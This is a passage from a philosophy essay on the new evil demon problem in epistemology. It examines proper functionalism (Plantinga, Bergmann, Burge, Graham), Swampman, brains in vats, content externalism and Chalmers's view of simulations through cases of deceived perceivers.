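Plantinga thinks that a reliable process is not enough for warrant. In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga give the example of Sam, who has a rare brain lesion. The lesion causes several belief-forming processes, most of which produce absurd beliefs, but one always produces the belief that he has a brain lesion. That process never goes wrong, because only people with the lesion have it. Yet Sam has no evidence for the belief and clearly does not know it is true. On their account, he is right only by accident, because his brain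 is malfunctioning.

Plantinga therefore proposes that a belief has warrant if and only if it meets four conditions:

- **Proper function.** The faculties that formed the belief were working properly.
- **Suitable environment.** The believer was in the sort of environment for which God or evolution designed those faculties.
- **Aim at truth.** The purpose of those faculties, in forming the belief, was to produce true beliefs.
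- **Good design.** Faculties with this design are very likely to produce true beliefs when they work properly in such an environment.

Among beliefs that meet these conditions, the ones that a person holds more firmly have more warrant.

A faculty works properly when it works the way it is supposed to, and Plantinga calls this way of working its design plan. The phrase need not imply a designer. A resting human heart is supposed to beat about 50 to 80 times a minute, and people can agree on this without agreeing on whether God or evolution is responsible. Plantinga himself, however, argues that evolution alone could not give anything a function. A faculty can also work properly when most people's do not. If a nuclear disaster left nearly everyone blind, the few people who could still see would not have defective eyes.

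To show why the environment matters, Plantinga imagines that you pass a thorough check of your mental faculties and are then moved, without noticing, to a planet near Alpha Centauri. Invisible elephants there give off radiation that makes human beings believe that a trumpet is sounding nearby. One wanders past and you form that belief. Your faculties are working properly, but the belief has little warrant, and this would be so even if it happened to be true because somebody was playing a trumpet in a soundproof booth nearby.

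The condition about truth excludes beliefs that serve some other purpose. A seriously ill patient may be much more confident of recovery than the statistics support, because such optimism helps people survive. His mind may be working as it should in ordinary surroundings, but the part that produces this optimism is not aimed at truth. The condition about design excludes the beliefs of creatures made by a well-meaning but incompetent angel, who tries to make them capable of knowledge but leaves them with mostly absurd beliefs. In the version in Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), they confuse horses with hearses and believe that cowboys rode hearses.

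If Vicki has ordinary human faculties, she fails only the environment condition. Her visual system has the same purpose and design as Norma's, and it processes the computer's signals just as Norma's processes light from the pond. The condition explains why Vicki does not know that it is raining, although she believes it and happens to be right. It does not imply that she is irrational or to blame. Plantinga gives the example of a visitor to Alpha Centauri who suddenly believes, because of an invisible elephant, that a large grey object is nearby. He says the visitor may be perfectly rational and may be violating no duty, and denies only that the belief has much warrant.

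Plantinga later found that his four conditions were not enough for knowledge. In one of his examples, he leaves his Chevrolet van in the football coach's parking space, and the coach's assistants tow it away and destroy it. Meanwhile, he has won another Chevrolet van in a competition but has not yet heard. His faculties are working properly and he is on earth, the environment they are suited to, but his belief that he owns a Chevrolet van is true only by luck.

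His solution was to distinguish two kinds of environment. The maxienvironment consists of general features such as light, air, stable objects and other people. The minienvironment consists of the particular circumstances in which someone forms a belief. For a belief to have enough warrant for knowledge, the minienvironment must also be favourable, which means roughly that the believer's faculties can be counted on to get things right there. In the van example it is unfavourable, because Plantinga cannot tell from the stadium whether his old van still exists. His belief still has some warrant. False beliefs can also have some warrant, such as Norma's belief that the plastic decoy is a duck.

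Philosophers have found it difficult to say exactly what makes a minienvironment favourable. Plantinga suggested that it must contain no fact that the believer's faculties cannot detect and that would make the belief improbable. Thad Botham replied with a case in which you see Paul across the street and recognise him. Thousands of miles away, Paul's uncle has just told a friend, falsely, that Paul has an identical twin who is visiting him. You cannot detect that the uncle said this, and his saying it makes it less probable that the man you see is Paul, but surely you know that it is Paul. Boyce and Plantinga now propose that the minienvironment must contain no undetectable fact that rules out something your faculties take for granted, such as that no lookalike is nearby. They half expect another counterexample. Vicki's case does not depend on the outcome, because her maxienvironment is already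 wrong.

### Justification without the right environment

Bergmann's *Externalist Justification without Reliability* (2004) uses Plantinga's conditions to explain justification instead of knowledge. Bergmann wants to remain an externalist while accepting that a demon's victim can be justified even though her beliefs come from completely unreliable processes. Graham explains in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (2023) that Bergmann removes the environment condition. On this account, a belief is justified if and only if it was formed by properly working faculties that aim at truth and are reliable in the environment they were designed for. In a 2006 book, Bergmann added that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated.

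Vicki's belief about the duck meets all of these conditions. Despite the title of the 2004 paper, the theory still requires a kind of reliability. It doesn't require in-place reliability, but Vicki's eyesight must be reliable in the sort of place that human eyesight is for.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Bergmann uses "justified" to mean that a belief is a fitting response to the person's experience or other evidence, so he is claiming more than that Vicki is blameless. His theory can therefore distinguish her from Boris, whose belief about the duck comes from brainwashing rather than from a properly functioning faculty.

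The theory also explains how justification can be connected to truth without depending on the believer's current environment. People assume that an object continues to exist when something hides it from view. This assumption usually leads to true beliefs in our environment, but we can imagine one where it would not. On Bergmann's theory, the assumption is fitting for us because our faculties suit the first kind of environment, and it remains fitting if a demon moves us to the second. Creatures with a different design might be justified in responding differently to the same experience.

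The theory also applies when everyone is deceived. *Justification Without Awareness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that a demon might be deceiving all of us now and might continue indefinitely. Our beliefs would still be justified, provided our faculties were originally designed for truth and were reliable in the demon-free environment they were designed for.

This gives the verdict Bergmann wanted, but he got it by removing the one condition that Vicki fails. Someone who thinks she is not justified will ask why that condition should be removed.

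### Burge on normal conditions

Burge reaches a similar verdict from a theory of how perceptual states come to represent anything. On this theory, a type of visual state represents roundness partly because, in the past, round things regularly caused states of that type and perceivers relied on those states to deal with round things successfully. The normal conditions for a perceptual state are the conditions in which states of its type acquired their content in this way, and any relevantly similar conditions.

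A faculty's normal conditions can therefore be missing from much of the actual world and exist in a merely possible one. Most of the universe is dark and empty, and human eyes did not develop in such conditions, but a merely possible planet with sunlight and solid objects could provide the normal ones.

Burge holds that a perceptual state contributes to the warrant for a belief if and only if states of that type are reliably accurate in normal conditions. Some types of perceptual state do not meet this condition. For example, a rabbit may often see danger where there is none, because running needlessly is much less harmful than failing to run from a fox. Its perception of danger can then be unreliable even in the fields where rabbits evolved, in which case it provides no warrant for believing that danger is near. Home-world reliabilism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes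 to Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer, is close to Burge's view.

On Burge's theory, Vicki's belief is warranted because her visual states belong to the same reliable types as Norma's. The normal conditions for human vision do not depend on who is speaking, so both she and we can truly say that her belief is warranted. The theory also has the desired result for the clairvoyant aliens, whether or not they are in a vat. Graham concludes that it is better than Goldman's and Sosa's theories as an account of which beliefs are warranted.

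But a theory can classify the cases correctly without explaining them. Burge himself asked why success in the normal environment should matter to a perceiver who is in a different one. Warrant is supposed to be a good route to truth for a particular person at a particular time, but in the vat, Vicki's perception gives her false beliefs.

The easy answer is that Vicki's perception would be reliable in normal conditions. Graham objects with an analogy. The Scottish banknotes in his wallet would buy coffee in Glasgow, but he is in New Jersey, where they are no use because cafes will not take them. Similarly, a reliabilist who denies that Vicki's belief is justified in the vat can agree that it would be justified in the park.

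Burge argues that warrant requires reliability, and that this reliability must be non-accidental and help explain the nature of the perceptual states. He holds that only reliability in normal conditions does this, so what happens in other environments is irrelevant to warrant. He concludes that moving someone from the park to the vat without her knowledge does not change whether her beliefs are warranted.

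Graham calls this conclusion a "complete non-sequitur". A critic could accept every step up to and including the special status of normal conditions, yet hold that perception provides warrant only while the perceiver is in them. Nothing in Burge's argument shows that this view is wrong. The argument works better against internalists such as Pollock and Cruz, who infer from the brain-in-a-vat case that reliability never matters. Burge can reply that warrant may still require reliability in normal conditions, even if perception is unreliable in abnormal ones.

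Burge also mentions someone who wanders into a place where illusions naturally occur. He says that she does not lose her warrant merely by wandering there, and that the vat is just a more extreme example. Many people will agree about the wanderer, but Graham points out that the critic, who thinks that warrant lapses in abnormal conditions, will not accept this without an argument.

### From functions to grades of warrant

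Graham tries to supply the missing explanation with an account of functions. He begins with Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts both pump blood and make a rhythmic noise, but we have them because they pump blood, not because they make noise, so their function is to pump blood. Similarly, the function of noses is to warm and moisten air, although they can also hold rings.

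Wright's proposal has trouble with defective organs. A badly malformed heart that has never pumped anything is still supposed to pump blood, but pumping blood can't explain why that heart exists. Graham therefore argues that its function is to pump blood because it exists partly as a result of earlier hearts having done so. Natural selection is one mechanism that can connect past effects with present organs. If green beetles had more surviving offspring than brown ones because birds overlooked them, then today's beetles are green because green hid their ancestors, and the colour's function is to hide them.

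A history of this kind determines a thing's normal operation and normal conditions as well as its function. Normal operation is the way the thing worked when it had the effect that became its function, and normal conditions are those in which it worked that way. A heart beats normally, for example, when it beats in the way that circulated blood in the past, so we cannot say what a normal heartbeat is without mentioning circulation.

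Something can have a function without performing it reliably. Nearly every sperm fails to fertilise an egg, and a species can survive on a tiny rate of success. A heart, in contrast, has to pump almost all the time. Graham thinks that human perception is like the heart, and that its function is to produce true beliefs reliably. He regards this as a known fact about how natural selection shaped us, though he admits that perception consists of many capacities, some of which may not have this function. His explanation of Vicki's warrant depends on this assumption. If selection had favoured useful illusions about ponds and ducks, her eyesight could work normally without providing any warrant.

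Given the assumption, there is a normal route to perceptual truth, which starts with a faculty working normally and continues through normal conditions to a true belief. Graham divides warrant into grades according to how far along this route a belief gets:

- **Grade one.** The belief comes from normally functioning perception, which has the function of reliably producing true beliefs.
- **Grade two.** The belief has grade one, and the believer is in normal conditions.
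- **Grade three.** The belief has grade two, and is true as a result of the faculty's working normally in those conditions.
- **Grade four.** The belief has grade three, and the believer would not easily have formed a false belief in this way.
- **Grade five.** The belief has grade three, and the believer could not have formed a false belief in this way in any possible world.

Grade one is close to what Bergmann calls justification. Grade two requires that the belief is very likely to be true where the believer actually is, which is roughly what heroic reliabilists such as Lyons and Senor demand. Grade four is close to Plantinga's final account of the warrant that knowledge needs. Grade five requires the sort of certainty that Descartes found in the thought that he was thinking, and perceptual beliefs presumably never reach it. Graham is committed only to the first two grades and offers the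 others as possibilities.

The table shows how the first four grades apply to some familiar beliefs, assuming that brainwashing is not a normal way for perception to work.

| Belief | Grade one | Grade two | Grade three | Grade four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norma's, that there is a duck on the pond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a decoy could easily have fooled her |
| Norma's, that the plastic decoy is a duck | Yes | Yes | No | No |
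| Vicki's, that there is a duck on the pond | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vicki's, that it is raining | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boris's, that there is a duck on the pond | No | No | No | No |

Vicki's belief about the rain is true, but this does not raise its grade, because she did not reach the truth in the normal way.

Graham compares Vicki's perception to a heart that surgeons have removed and placed in a sterile dish while they repair the surrounding tissue. Wires stimulate the heart, and it beats just as it should. It is not fulfilling its function, because no blood passes through it (the surgeons may be flushing it with orange juice), but nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, a car on a mechanic's lift can be in perfect working order although it cannot take you anywhere.

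These examples show that a thing can work properly without succeeding. They also distinguish Graham's answer from the easy one, which relies on what Vicki's perception would do in the park. Graham says that her perception is working normally now, in the vat, and that a history of getting things right determines what working normally is. This requires her to have such a history, so Graham has in mind an ordinary human being who ends up in a vat, not a brain that has no connection with anybody's past.

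### Swampman

A creature with no history is a problem for the view that warrant depends on history. In a story by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and destroys him. By coincidence, it also rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman, who behaves as Davidson would have done. Swampman has no designer and no ancestors. In 1993 Sosa argued that Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away", so warrant cannot require a design plan.

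Boyce and Plantinga reply that they doubt a person could come into existence by accident, as Swampman does. They add that if this is possible, perhaps he could acquire a design plan by accident too. That would preserve the verdict that his beliefs are warranted, but it leaves the notion of a design plan with very little content. It is hard to see what would make one way of working the right way for him, if not a designer or past success.

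Their other reply is to deny that Swampman's beliefs are warranted. When an ordinary woman sees a tree and believes it is there, we assume she is forming her belief the way human beings are supposed to. If Swampman has no design, there is no way he is supposed to form beliefs, so when he gets things right, he does so by accident, like the people in Gettier's cases. Critics will find this hard to accept because his eyes respond to trees as dependably as Davidson's did, so his later successes do not seem accidental, even though his origin was.

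The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further replies that try to explain why people think Swampman's beliefs are warranted. Bergmann suggests that we regard these beliefs as fitting responses to his experience only because we tacitly think of him as functioning properly. Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon suggest that we rely on the principle that if one subject's belief is warranted, so is the same belief formed in the same way by anyone in a relevantly similar environment. They argue that this principle has counterexamples. If they are right, we should be less confident in the judgement about Swampman, though it could still be correct.

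Graham responds in a different way, by arguing that God and natural selection are not the only sources of functions. A function requires only that a thing exists now because of what it did earlier, and this can happen within a single life. In trial-and-error learning, for example, a way of behaving persists because it has worked. Connections between nerve cells can also persist because of their effects. (If selection without ancestors is enough, the training of an AI system might produce functions as well.)

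Living things also maintain themselves. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body repairs the heart and replaces its cells. The heart someone has today therefore exists partly because of what it did last year. Swampman's heart begins this cycle when it starts to beat, so it can soon acquire the function of pumping blood. His eyesight could acquire a function in a similar way if seeing correctly helps him find food and avoid drowning.

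This seems to me the best reply available to a proper functionalist, but it does not cover everything Sosa claimed. Swampman needs some time to build up a history, so his first belief, that there is a tree in front of him, has no warrant of any grade. An hour later, the same belief based on the same experience may have warrant. Graham can accept this, and some people will not mind a short delay, but an internalist will say that nothing relevant to justification has changed.

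The reply may also make functions too easy to acquire. Truetemp's implanted thermometer gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Graham says these beliefs are unwarranted because Truetemp did not acquire the device in a way that produces functions for him. But suppose these beliefs save him from freezing every winter, and his brain preserves its connections with the device for that reason. By the reasoning that helps Swampman, those connections could eventually acquire a function. Truetemp's beliefs would then become warranted, even though he still has no idea where they come from.

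### Boltzmann brains and senses that were never reliable

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from the random movement of matter. Graham describes one that duplicates a human brain and floats in a pool of nutrients on a barren rock, with no causal connection to any human being. If it has Norma's experiences, it seems to be deceived in much the same way as Vicki. But it has no history of successful perception and little prospect of acquiring one, because unlike Swampman it has no ducks, trees or food to interact with.

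Graham answers that a chance duplicate of a brain on a barren rock would have no experiences, because he thinks that mental states depend on relations to a wider environment. There would then be no beliefs to assess. Burge, Davidson and several others hold similar views about the mind. Readers who think that a perfect copy of a brain would have some kind of experience will not find Graham's answer convincing, and on their view his theory implies that the copy's perceptual beliefs have no warrant at all.

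The third case relies on natural selection, not on accidents or on doubts about what is possible. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, which need not be accuracy. Suppose that Tess belongs to a species whose eyesight evolved where false alarms did little harm and missing a real animal was usually fatal, so that most of what its members seem to see is not there. One afternoon her experiences match Norma's exactly, and she believes that there is a duck on the pond. Her eyesight is working as it always has, in the conditions where it evolved, and she has no reason to distrust it.

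On Graham's theory, Tess's belief does not even reach grade one, because her eyesight does not have the function of reliably producing true beliefs. Bergmann and Burge must agree that her eyesight provides no warrant, since their theories also require reliability in the environment that formed the faculty. An internalist will say that Tess is exactly as justified as Norma and Vicki.

Graham accepts this consequence. Of the three claims that cannot all be true, he had seemed to keep the claim that taking experience at face value justifies a belief in every possible world. Because creatures like Tess are possible, he can keep only the conditional claim that if a kind of experience is reliable in its normal conditions, then it justifies beliefs in every world. He therefore concedes to heroic reliabilists that experience does not justify beliefs just by being the experience it is. If our own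 senses had never been reliable even in their normal conditions, nobody's perceptual beliefs would ever have been warranted, including Norma's.

According to Graham, philosophers who accept that perception is only contingently reliable must give up either the requirement of reliability or the idea that experience always justifies belief. Earlier philosophers did not face this choice because they denied that perception's reliability is contingent. Descartes argued that God is not a deceiver and exists in every possible world, so certain patterns of experience must be reliable in all of them. Berkeley and Kant, in different ways, held that experience helps to make up the world we perceive, which also guaranteed a fit between the two.

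### Whether the lowest grade is warrant

Graham concedes that Vicki's belief lacks grade two and every higher grade. A heroic reliabilist can therefore agree with him about how her perception works, how often it is right and what its history is, and still refuse to call grade one a kind of warrant. Graham offers four reasons for calling it that, and he thinks each is stronger than the one before.

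Graham's weakest reason is that normal functioning is part of a good route to truth, so Vicki has at least completed the first stage. But completing the first stage is not much use to someone who cannot continue. His second reason is that normal functioning is not an accidental part of the route, since it helps explain why perception succeeds when it does. His third is that normal functioning is part of the route by nature, because to function normally is to work in the way that reliably produced true beliefs in the past.

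The final reason concerns norms. We can judge anything that has a function by whether it fulfills that function and by whether it works as it should. The heart in the dish and Vicki's perception both fail the first standard but meet the second. For Vicki's perception, we can explain the second standard only by mentioning reliable true belief. Graham concludes that she meets a norm concerned with truth, and that warrant consists in meeting such a norm.

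These reasons connect Vicki's belief to the truth more closely than the easy answer did, but they may not answer the objection about the banknotes. Graham's Scottish notes are genuine because a bank issued them properly. This distinguishes them from forgeries wherever he takes them, but they still will not buy coffee in New Jersey. A heroic reliabilist could say that Vicki's belief is likewise the proper product of a good faculty and that it is worthless as a guide to truth where she is. To rule this out, Graham would have to show that warrant can consist in having been properly produced, and his opponents will say that this is the point at issue.

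Even so, heroic reliabilists cannot describe Vicki fully by saying that she is rational or blameless. Tess is equally rational and blameless, but only Vicki is using a faculty that developed as it did because it produced true beliefs. That is a real difference between them, whether or not we call it warrant.

Graham's account does not fully satisfy internalists who want Vicki to be as justified as Norma, because Norma's belief has the lowest grade of warrant, as Vicki's does, and higher grades as well. His reason for granting Vicki warrant also has little to do with why people wanted to call her justified. They wanted to because everything seems to her just as it does to Norma and she responds sensibly to it, and both are equally true of Tess.

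## Lifelong, recent, partial and simulated deceptions

Graham's explanation of Vicki's warrant assumes that she dealt with real ponds and ducks before she ended up in the vat, but this is not part of her story. The story also leaves open whether the computer runs a lasting model of a park or just feeds her one experience after another. Such details can affect whether her beliefs are false and whether they are justified.

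### What a lifelong brain in a vat can think about

In the story, Vicki believes exactly what Norma believes, that there is a duck on the pond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) defines content externalism as the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment. This view makes it doubtful that someone who has always been in a vat would share Norma's belief. It is a theory about what people think, not about when they are justified, so a philosopher can accept it without being an externalist about justification.

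The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with two physically identical people, here called Ada and Bea, who grew up in different communities. Ada's community uses the word "gold" for the metal whose atoms have 79 protons, and Bea's uses it for a different metal that looks much the same. If each of them points at a lump of Bea's metal and says "That is gold", Ada is wrong and Bea is right, so they have different beliefs despite being physically identical. The encyclopedia's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* sets out Putnam's explanation, which is that words like "gold" and "water" get their meaning partly from our causal dealings with gold and water.

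Putnam thought that mental images work in a similar way. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mars has no trees, and a Martian looks at a blob of paint that happens to resemble one. His mental image is exactly like yours when you picture a tree, but Putnam judges that it does not represent a tree, because nothing connects the Martian to trees.

A brain that has always been in a vat may be in the same position. Suppose that such a brain and its computer came into existence by chance, that nobody in its universe has ever seen a duck, and that it thinks the words "There is a duck on the pond". *Reliabilism and Brains in Vats* (Altschul, 2011) lists three things that the brain's words might refer to on Putnam's view. Here, "duck" might refer to a duck "in the image" that the computer presents, the electrical impulses that cause the brain's duck experiences, or the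 part of the program that produces them, none of which is a bird.

Putnam used this idea to argue that we are not such brains. Applied to Norma, the argument is:

1. If Norma has always been a brain in a vat, her word "vat" refers at most to vats in the image.
2. In that case, her sentence "I have always been a brain in a vat" says that she is a brain in one of the vats in the image. This is false, because the image shows a woman walking in a park.
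3. If Norma has not always been a brain in a vat, the sentence is false in its ordinary sense.
4. Therefore, the sentence is false either way.

This conclusion is about a sentence, so to infer that she has not always been in a vat, Norma also has to know that the sentence means what it does in ordinary English. It is debatable whether she can take that for granted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves.

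The theory behind the argument affects the new evil demon problem even if the argument doesn't refute the sceptic. If the lifelong brain's word "duck" refers to part of the program, its belief that there is a duck on the pond is true whenever that part is running. Most of its perceptual beliefs would then be true, and the process that forms them would be reliable.

Altschul also considers the possibility that the word refers to nothing. Gareth Evans argued that nobody can have a thought about a particular object, such as "That duck is asleep", if the object doesn't exist. On this view, the brain would have no belief to assess. Evans's view is controversial, but Altschul argues that internalists must at least be able to say what the brain believes before they call its belief justified. So the lifelong brain in a vat is not a clear case of an unreliable process forming a justified belief.

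These results depend on where the brain came from as well as how long it has been in the vat. As Altschul explains, Burge allows that a creature's perceptual states can get their content from its ancestors' interactions with the world. For example, an animal may see something harmless as a predator that died out before the animal was born. So if someone put a human baby in a vat at birth, the child might still see things as round or red, and be wrong about them. Putnam's argument requires a brain with no such ancestors, so he supposes that the whole situation arose at random.

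### Someone envatted yesterday

Now suppose that Vicki lived an ordinary life for thirty years and someone moved her brain to the vat last night. She learned the word "duck" by seeing ducks, and one night in a vat doesn't change what she means by it. If she believes this morning that there is a duck on the pond, her belief is about a bird and is false, so Putnam's argument does not apply to her. Altschul notes that some philosophers think this limitation severely weakens the argument as a reply to scepticism, and he cites Wright's *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992).

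She is wrong about much less than the usual description of a vat suggests. She is mistaken about what is in front of her, but she still knows her name, where she grew up and what ducks look like.

Altschul thinks her new beliefs can be justified even on Goldman's original theory, because nearly all the beliefs she has ever formed by taking experience at face value were true. Suppose 95% of such beliefs were true before last night and 1% are true from now on. If she forms them at a steady pace and the threshold for reliability is 80%, the share of true beliefs over her lifetime will stay above the threshold for almost six years.

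This measure differs from in-place reliability, which has been close to zero since last night. Altschul defends the measure by imagining that Vicki is in the vat just long enough to form one belief and then returns to her body. He finds it implausible that her perception became unreliable for an instant and then recovered. He thinks it more natural to say that a reliable process made a mistake, as when someone is fooled by a single hologram.

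That seems right for a single instant, but the lifetime measure gives strange results over longer periods. If someone had moved Vicki to the vat when she was five, her ratio would have fallen below 0.8 in less than a year. Two people could have the same experiences in neighbouring vats, and only the one who arrived as an adult would be justified. It is hard to see why the justification for a belief about a duck today should depend on how many ducks the believer saw decades ago.

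Altschul adds that after many years in a vat, Vicki's words might come to refer to features of the program, which would make her beliefs true again. If this shift in reference happens before her lifetime ratio falls below the threshold, her beliefs are never unreliably formed. He thinks internalists have to show that the shift happens later, which would be difficult because both dates are so vague. But an internalist who measures reliability in the vat doesn't have to show this, because on that measure Vicki's beliefs are unreliably formed from the start.

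### Home-world reliabilism and the switch

Majors and Sawyer's home-world reliabilism, set out in *The epistemological argument for content externalism* (2005), requires a justified belief to come from a process that is reliable in the believer's home world, the set of environments that give her thoughts their content. Vicki's home world contains parks and ducks, and her perception is reliable there, so her belief can be justified however long she has been in the vat, as long as her thoughts are still about such things.

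Content externalism also gives home-world reliabilists a reply to the original problem. They can say that a subject whom a demon had deceived from the beginning would not have our thoughts, so she could not be our mental duplicate, and the new evil demon scenario is therefore impossible.

Comesaña had already shown in 2002 why this reply is not enough. He imagined a subject who interacts normally with her surroundings for thirty years and so acquires thoughts like ours. The day after her thirtieth birthday, a demon starts to deceive her. She seems no less justified than she was the day before, although most of her new beliefs about her surroundings are false. Such switching cases raise the problem again even if content externalism is true.

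Home-world reliabilists can agree that she is still justified, but only if they say that the demon took her out of her home world, even if she never left her chair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it odd that her thought "My new beliefs are justified" could then be true while her thought "A reliable process produced them" is false. This is less odd once we spell out the two claims, because the first is about how her perception performs at home and the second is about how it performs in her present circumstances. Home-world reliabilists also face a more serious difficulty, which Graham raised for Burge's similar view. They have to show why reliability in the park should justify a belief that Vicki forms in the vat.

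Home-world reliabilism can also be too strict about people who have never left their home world. Suppose philosophers discovered that nothing is really coloured. Everyone's colour beliefs would then be false in their home world, so the theory implies that nobody was ever justified in believing that grass is green. The encyclopedia questions whether this fits the intuition behind the new evil demon problem, since ordinary people could not have known what the philosophers discovered.

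### Two ways for things to seem the same

Internalists say that Vicki is as justified as Norma because everything seems the same to both of them. Howell (2014), in *Epistemic internalism and perceptual content*, argues that "seems the same" is ambiguous. It can mean that two experiences feel the same (have the same phenomenal character) or that they present the world as being the same way (have the same representational content).

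A demon who copies Norma's experiences copies their phenomenal character, or how they feel. But a belief about the world seems to get its support from an experience's content, or how the experience presents the world, rather than from how it feels. An externalist can therefore object that the internalist infers sameness of justification from sameness of feeling without showing that the content is the same.

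Howell argues that to close the gap, internalists must hold that the phenomenal character of an experience determines a content for it, whatever its causes or history. Many philosophers of mind reject this view and think experiences are more like written words. The letters "dog" stand for dogs because of how English speakers use them, and they could have stood for something else.

Howell also objects that the view implies that everyone misperceives colours. In his example, red apples give Jack the sensation that green apples give Jill, and the other way round. They behave alike, and both call tomatoes "red". If character determines content, their experiences present the same tomato as having two different colours. The tomato can't have both colours in the same place, and there is no good reason to say that only one of them sees it correctly. Howell concludes that neither does, and that the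 same is true of the rest of us, since we are in no better position.

He extends the argument to size with an example from Brad Thompson, in which everything on a distant planet, including the people, is twice as big as on Earth. Oscar on Earth and Big Oscar on the other planet have exactly the same experience when they look at their own Eiffel Towers. If these experiences have the same content, they can't both present the tower's size correctly. Internalism would then imply that perception misleads Norma in the park, and it could not explain how she knows what is around her.

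Internalists can resist some of these steps. Thompson and David Chalmers propose that the shared content of a colour experience is something like "the property that typically causes this experience in me". Jack and Jill can then both be right, because different sensations can pick out the same colour. Howell replies by imagining a demon who keeps changing what causes his victim's experiences. Nothing typically causes them, so on this proposal they do not present the world as being any particular way. The victim would then have less justification than an ordinary person with the same sensations, which internalists want to deny.

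Howell's distinction matters most when the victim has always been in the vat. If Vicki arrived yesterday, her experiences have the same causal history as Norma's, so even philosophers who think that content depends on history can agree that the two women's experiences have the same content. An internalist can therefore use Vicki's case against simple reliabilism without relying on the view that Howell attacks. But the internalist needs that view, or something like it, to make the stronger claim that any two people whose experiences feel the same are equally justified.

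### One real duck among decoys

Deception can also be local. In a well-known example, Reba looks at a real barn in an area full of fake barns that she could not tell from real ones. She correctly believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that she knows this, since she would have believed the same thing if she had looked at almost any other structure nearby.

We can do the same to Norma by putting nineteen perfect decoys on the pond around the only real duck. She happens to look at the duck. Nothing is wrong with her eyes, and she has no reason to suspect a trick, so her belief seems justified. It is also true, because the thing she sees is a duck. Still, it seems to be a matter of luck that she got it right. (Not everyone draws the line here. Sosa, for example, allows that people in such cases have a basic kind of knowledge.)

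One explanation is that to know something, a person must be able to rule out only the relevant ways of being wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach, a possibility is relevant if it is realistic, fairly likely, or true in a nearby possible world. The possibility that Norma is looking at a decoy is relevant because there are decoys next to the duck, so she does not know that she is looking at a duck. On an ordinary day, the possibility that she is a brain in a vat is not relevant, so she can know that she is looking at a duck even if she cannot rule that possibility out. The approach does not define relevance precisely, so it is unclear exactly how many decoys would take away her knowledge, or how near they would have to be.

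Altschul considers an internalist objection to reliabilism based on Reba's case. The internalist argues that a reliabilist must explain Reba's lack of knowledge by saying that her eyesight is unreliable among the fake barns, and must then also say that Vicki's perception is unreliable in the vat. Altschul answers that this follows only if reliability turns a true belief into knowledge. If reliability is a condition for justification, the reliabilist can say that Reba's belief is justified and true but falls short of knowledge for some other reason, as Smith's belief did in Gettier's case.

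Whether Norma's belief is reliably formed depends on how we describe the process that produced it. Using her eyesight, she is still right about most things in the park, but if the process is judging whether something on this pond is a duck, she would be right about only one object in twenty. This is the generality problem again, and her case looks like Vicki's only under the narrower description.

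An environment can be entirely fabricated and still contain no falsehood. In *The Debasing Demon*, Tana (2025) imagines a woman whose body is hooked up, without her knowledge, to a machine that replicates everything happening around her. She believes that she has hands, and she does. Tana thinks she doesn't know this, just as someone who dreams that she has hands doesn't know it from the dream. The comparison is apt if the machine's output matches the woman's surroundings by coincidence. But if the machine monitors her surroundings and passes on what it detects, it works more like a live camera feed, and it is less obvious that she lacks knowledge.

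### Chalmers on lasting simulations

In his essay *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers argues that people who have always lived in a computer simulation are not massively deceived. When such a person believes that there is a duck on the pond, there is one, although it consists of digital processes. Putnam argued that we could not have been in a vat all along. Chalmers allows that we might have been, but denies that most of our beliefs would then be false. (How likely it is that we are in a simulation is a separate question.)

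Chalmers argues that the hypothesis that we have always been in a simulation amounts to three suppositions. The first is that everything physicists now regard as fundamental consists of computations at a deeper level. If physicists discovered this, we would conclude that ducks are made of something unexpected, just as we did when we learned that they are mostly empty space. The second is that a being outside space and time created the physical world, and the third is that our minds are outside the physical world but receive information from it. If we learned that these were true as well, our ordinary beliefs about ducks could still be true. Chalmers concludes that if none of the three suppositions would make those beliefs false, neither would the simulation.

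One objection is that the person's brain is in a dark laboratory while she believes she is outside in the sun. Chalmers replies that the location of her brain doesn't determine what she means by "I am outside". If Descartes was right that our minds are not in space, your mind has never been in the sun either, but it can still be true that you are outside on a sunny day.

Another objection is that a simulated duck isn't a duck, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated storm does make simulated people wet. And a simulated duck isn't a duck in the language of the engineers who run the computer, because they learned the word "duck" from birds. The person inside has only ever applied the word to digital ducks, so content externalism suggests that she means something else by it.

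Shape and distance are harder cases. When she sees that the pond is round, she seems to be right only if something is round, and there may be nothing round in the computer. Chalmers thinks spatial experience picks out whatever properties normally cause it, and these could be digital. Howell finds this even less plausible than the corresponding view about colour, because it would make perception accurate in a demon world. He notes that Chalmers accepts this consequence, but he takes it as a reason to reject the view. Anyone who thinks seeing a round pond shows us what roundness is will side with Howell.

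Even if the argument works, it covers only some fabricated environments. Chalmers agrees that a person who entered a simulation recently is mostly wrong about her present surroundings, since her words still refer to things outside it. The argument also requires something in the computer to correspond to the things an inhabitant believes in. If the computer models a duck that swims behind the reeds and comes out again, the inhabitant can be right about where it went. If her experiences are random, or the computer only plays a recording of someone else's, there is no such duck for her beliefs to be about. If the people she meets have no minds, she is wrong whenever she believes one of them is happy.

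If a person's simulation is lasting and detailed enough, Chalmers's argument removes the conflict between reliabilism and the intuition about deceived subjects. Her perception is reliable in the simulation, so simple reliabilism can count her beliefs as justified. The argument doesn't help simple reliabilism with Vicki if she entered the vat yesterday.

### The debasing demon

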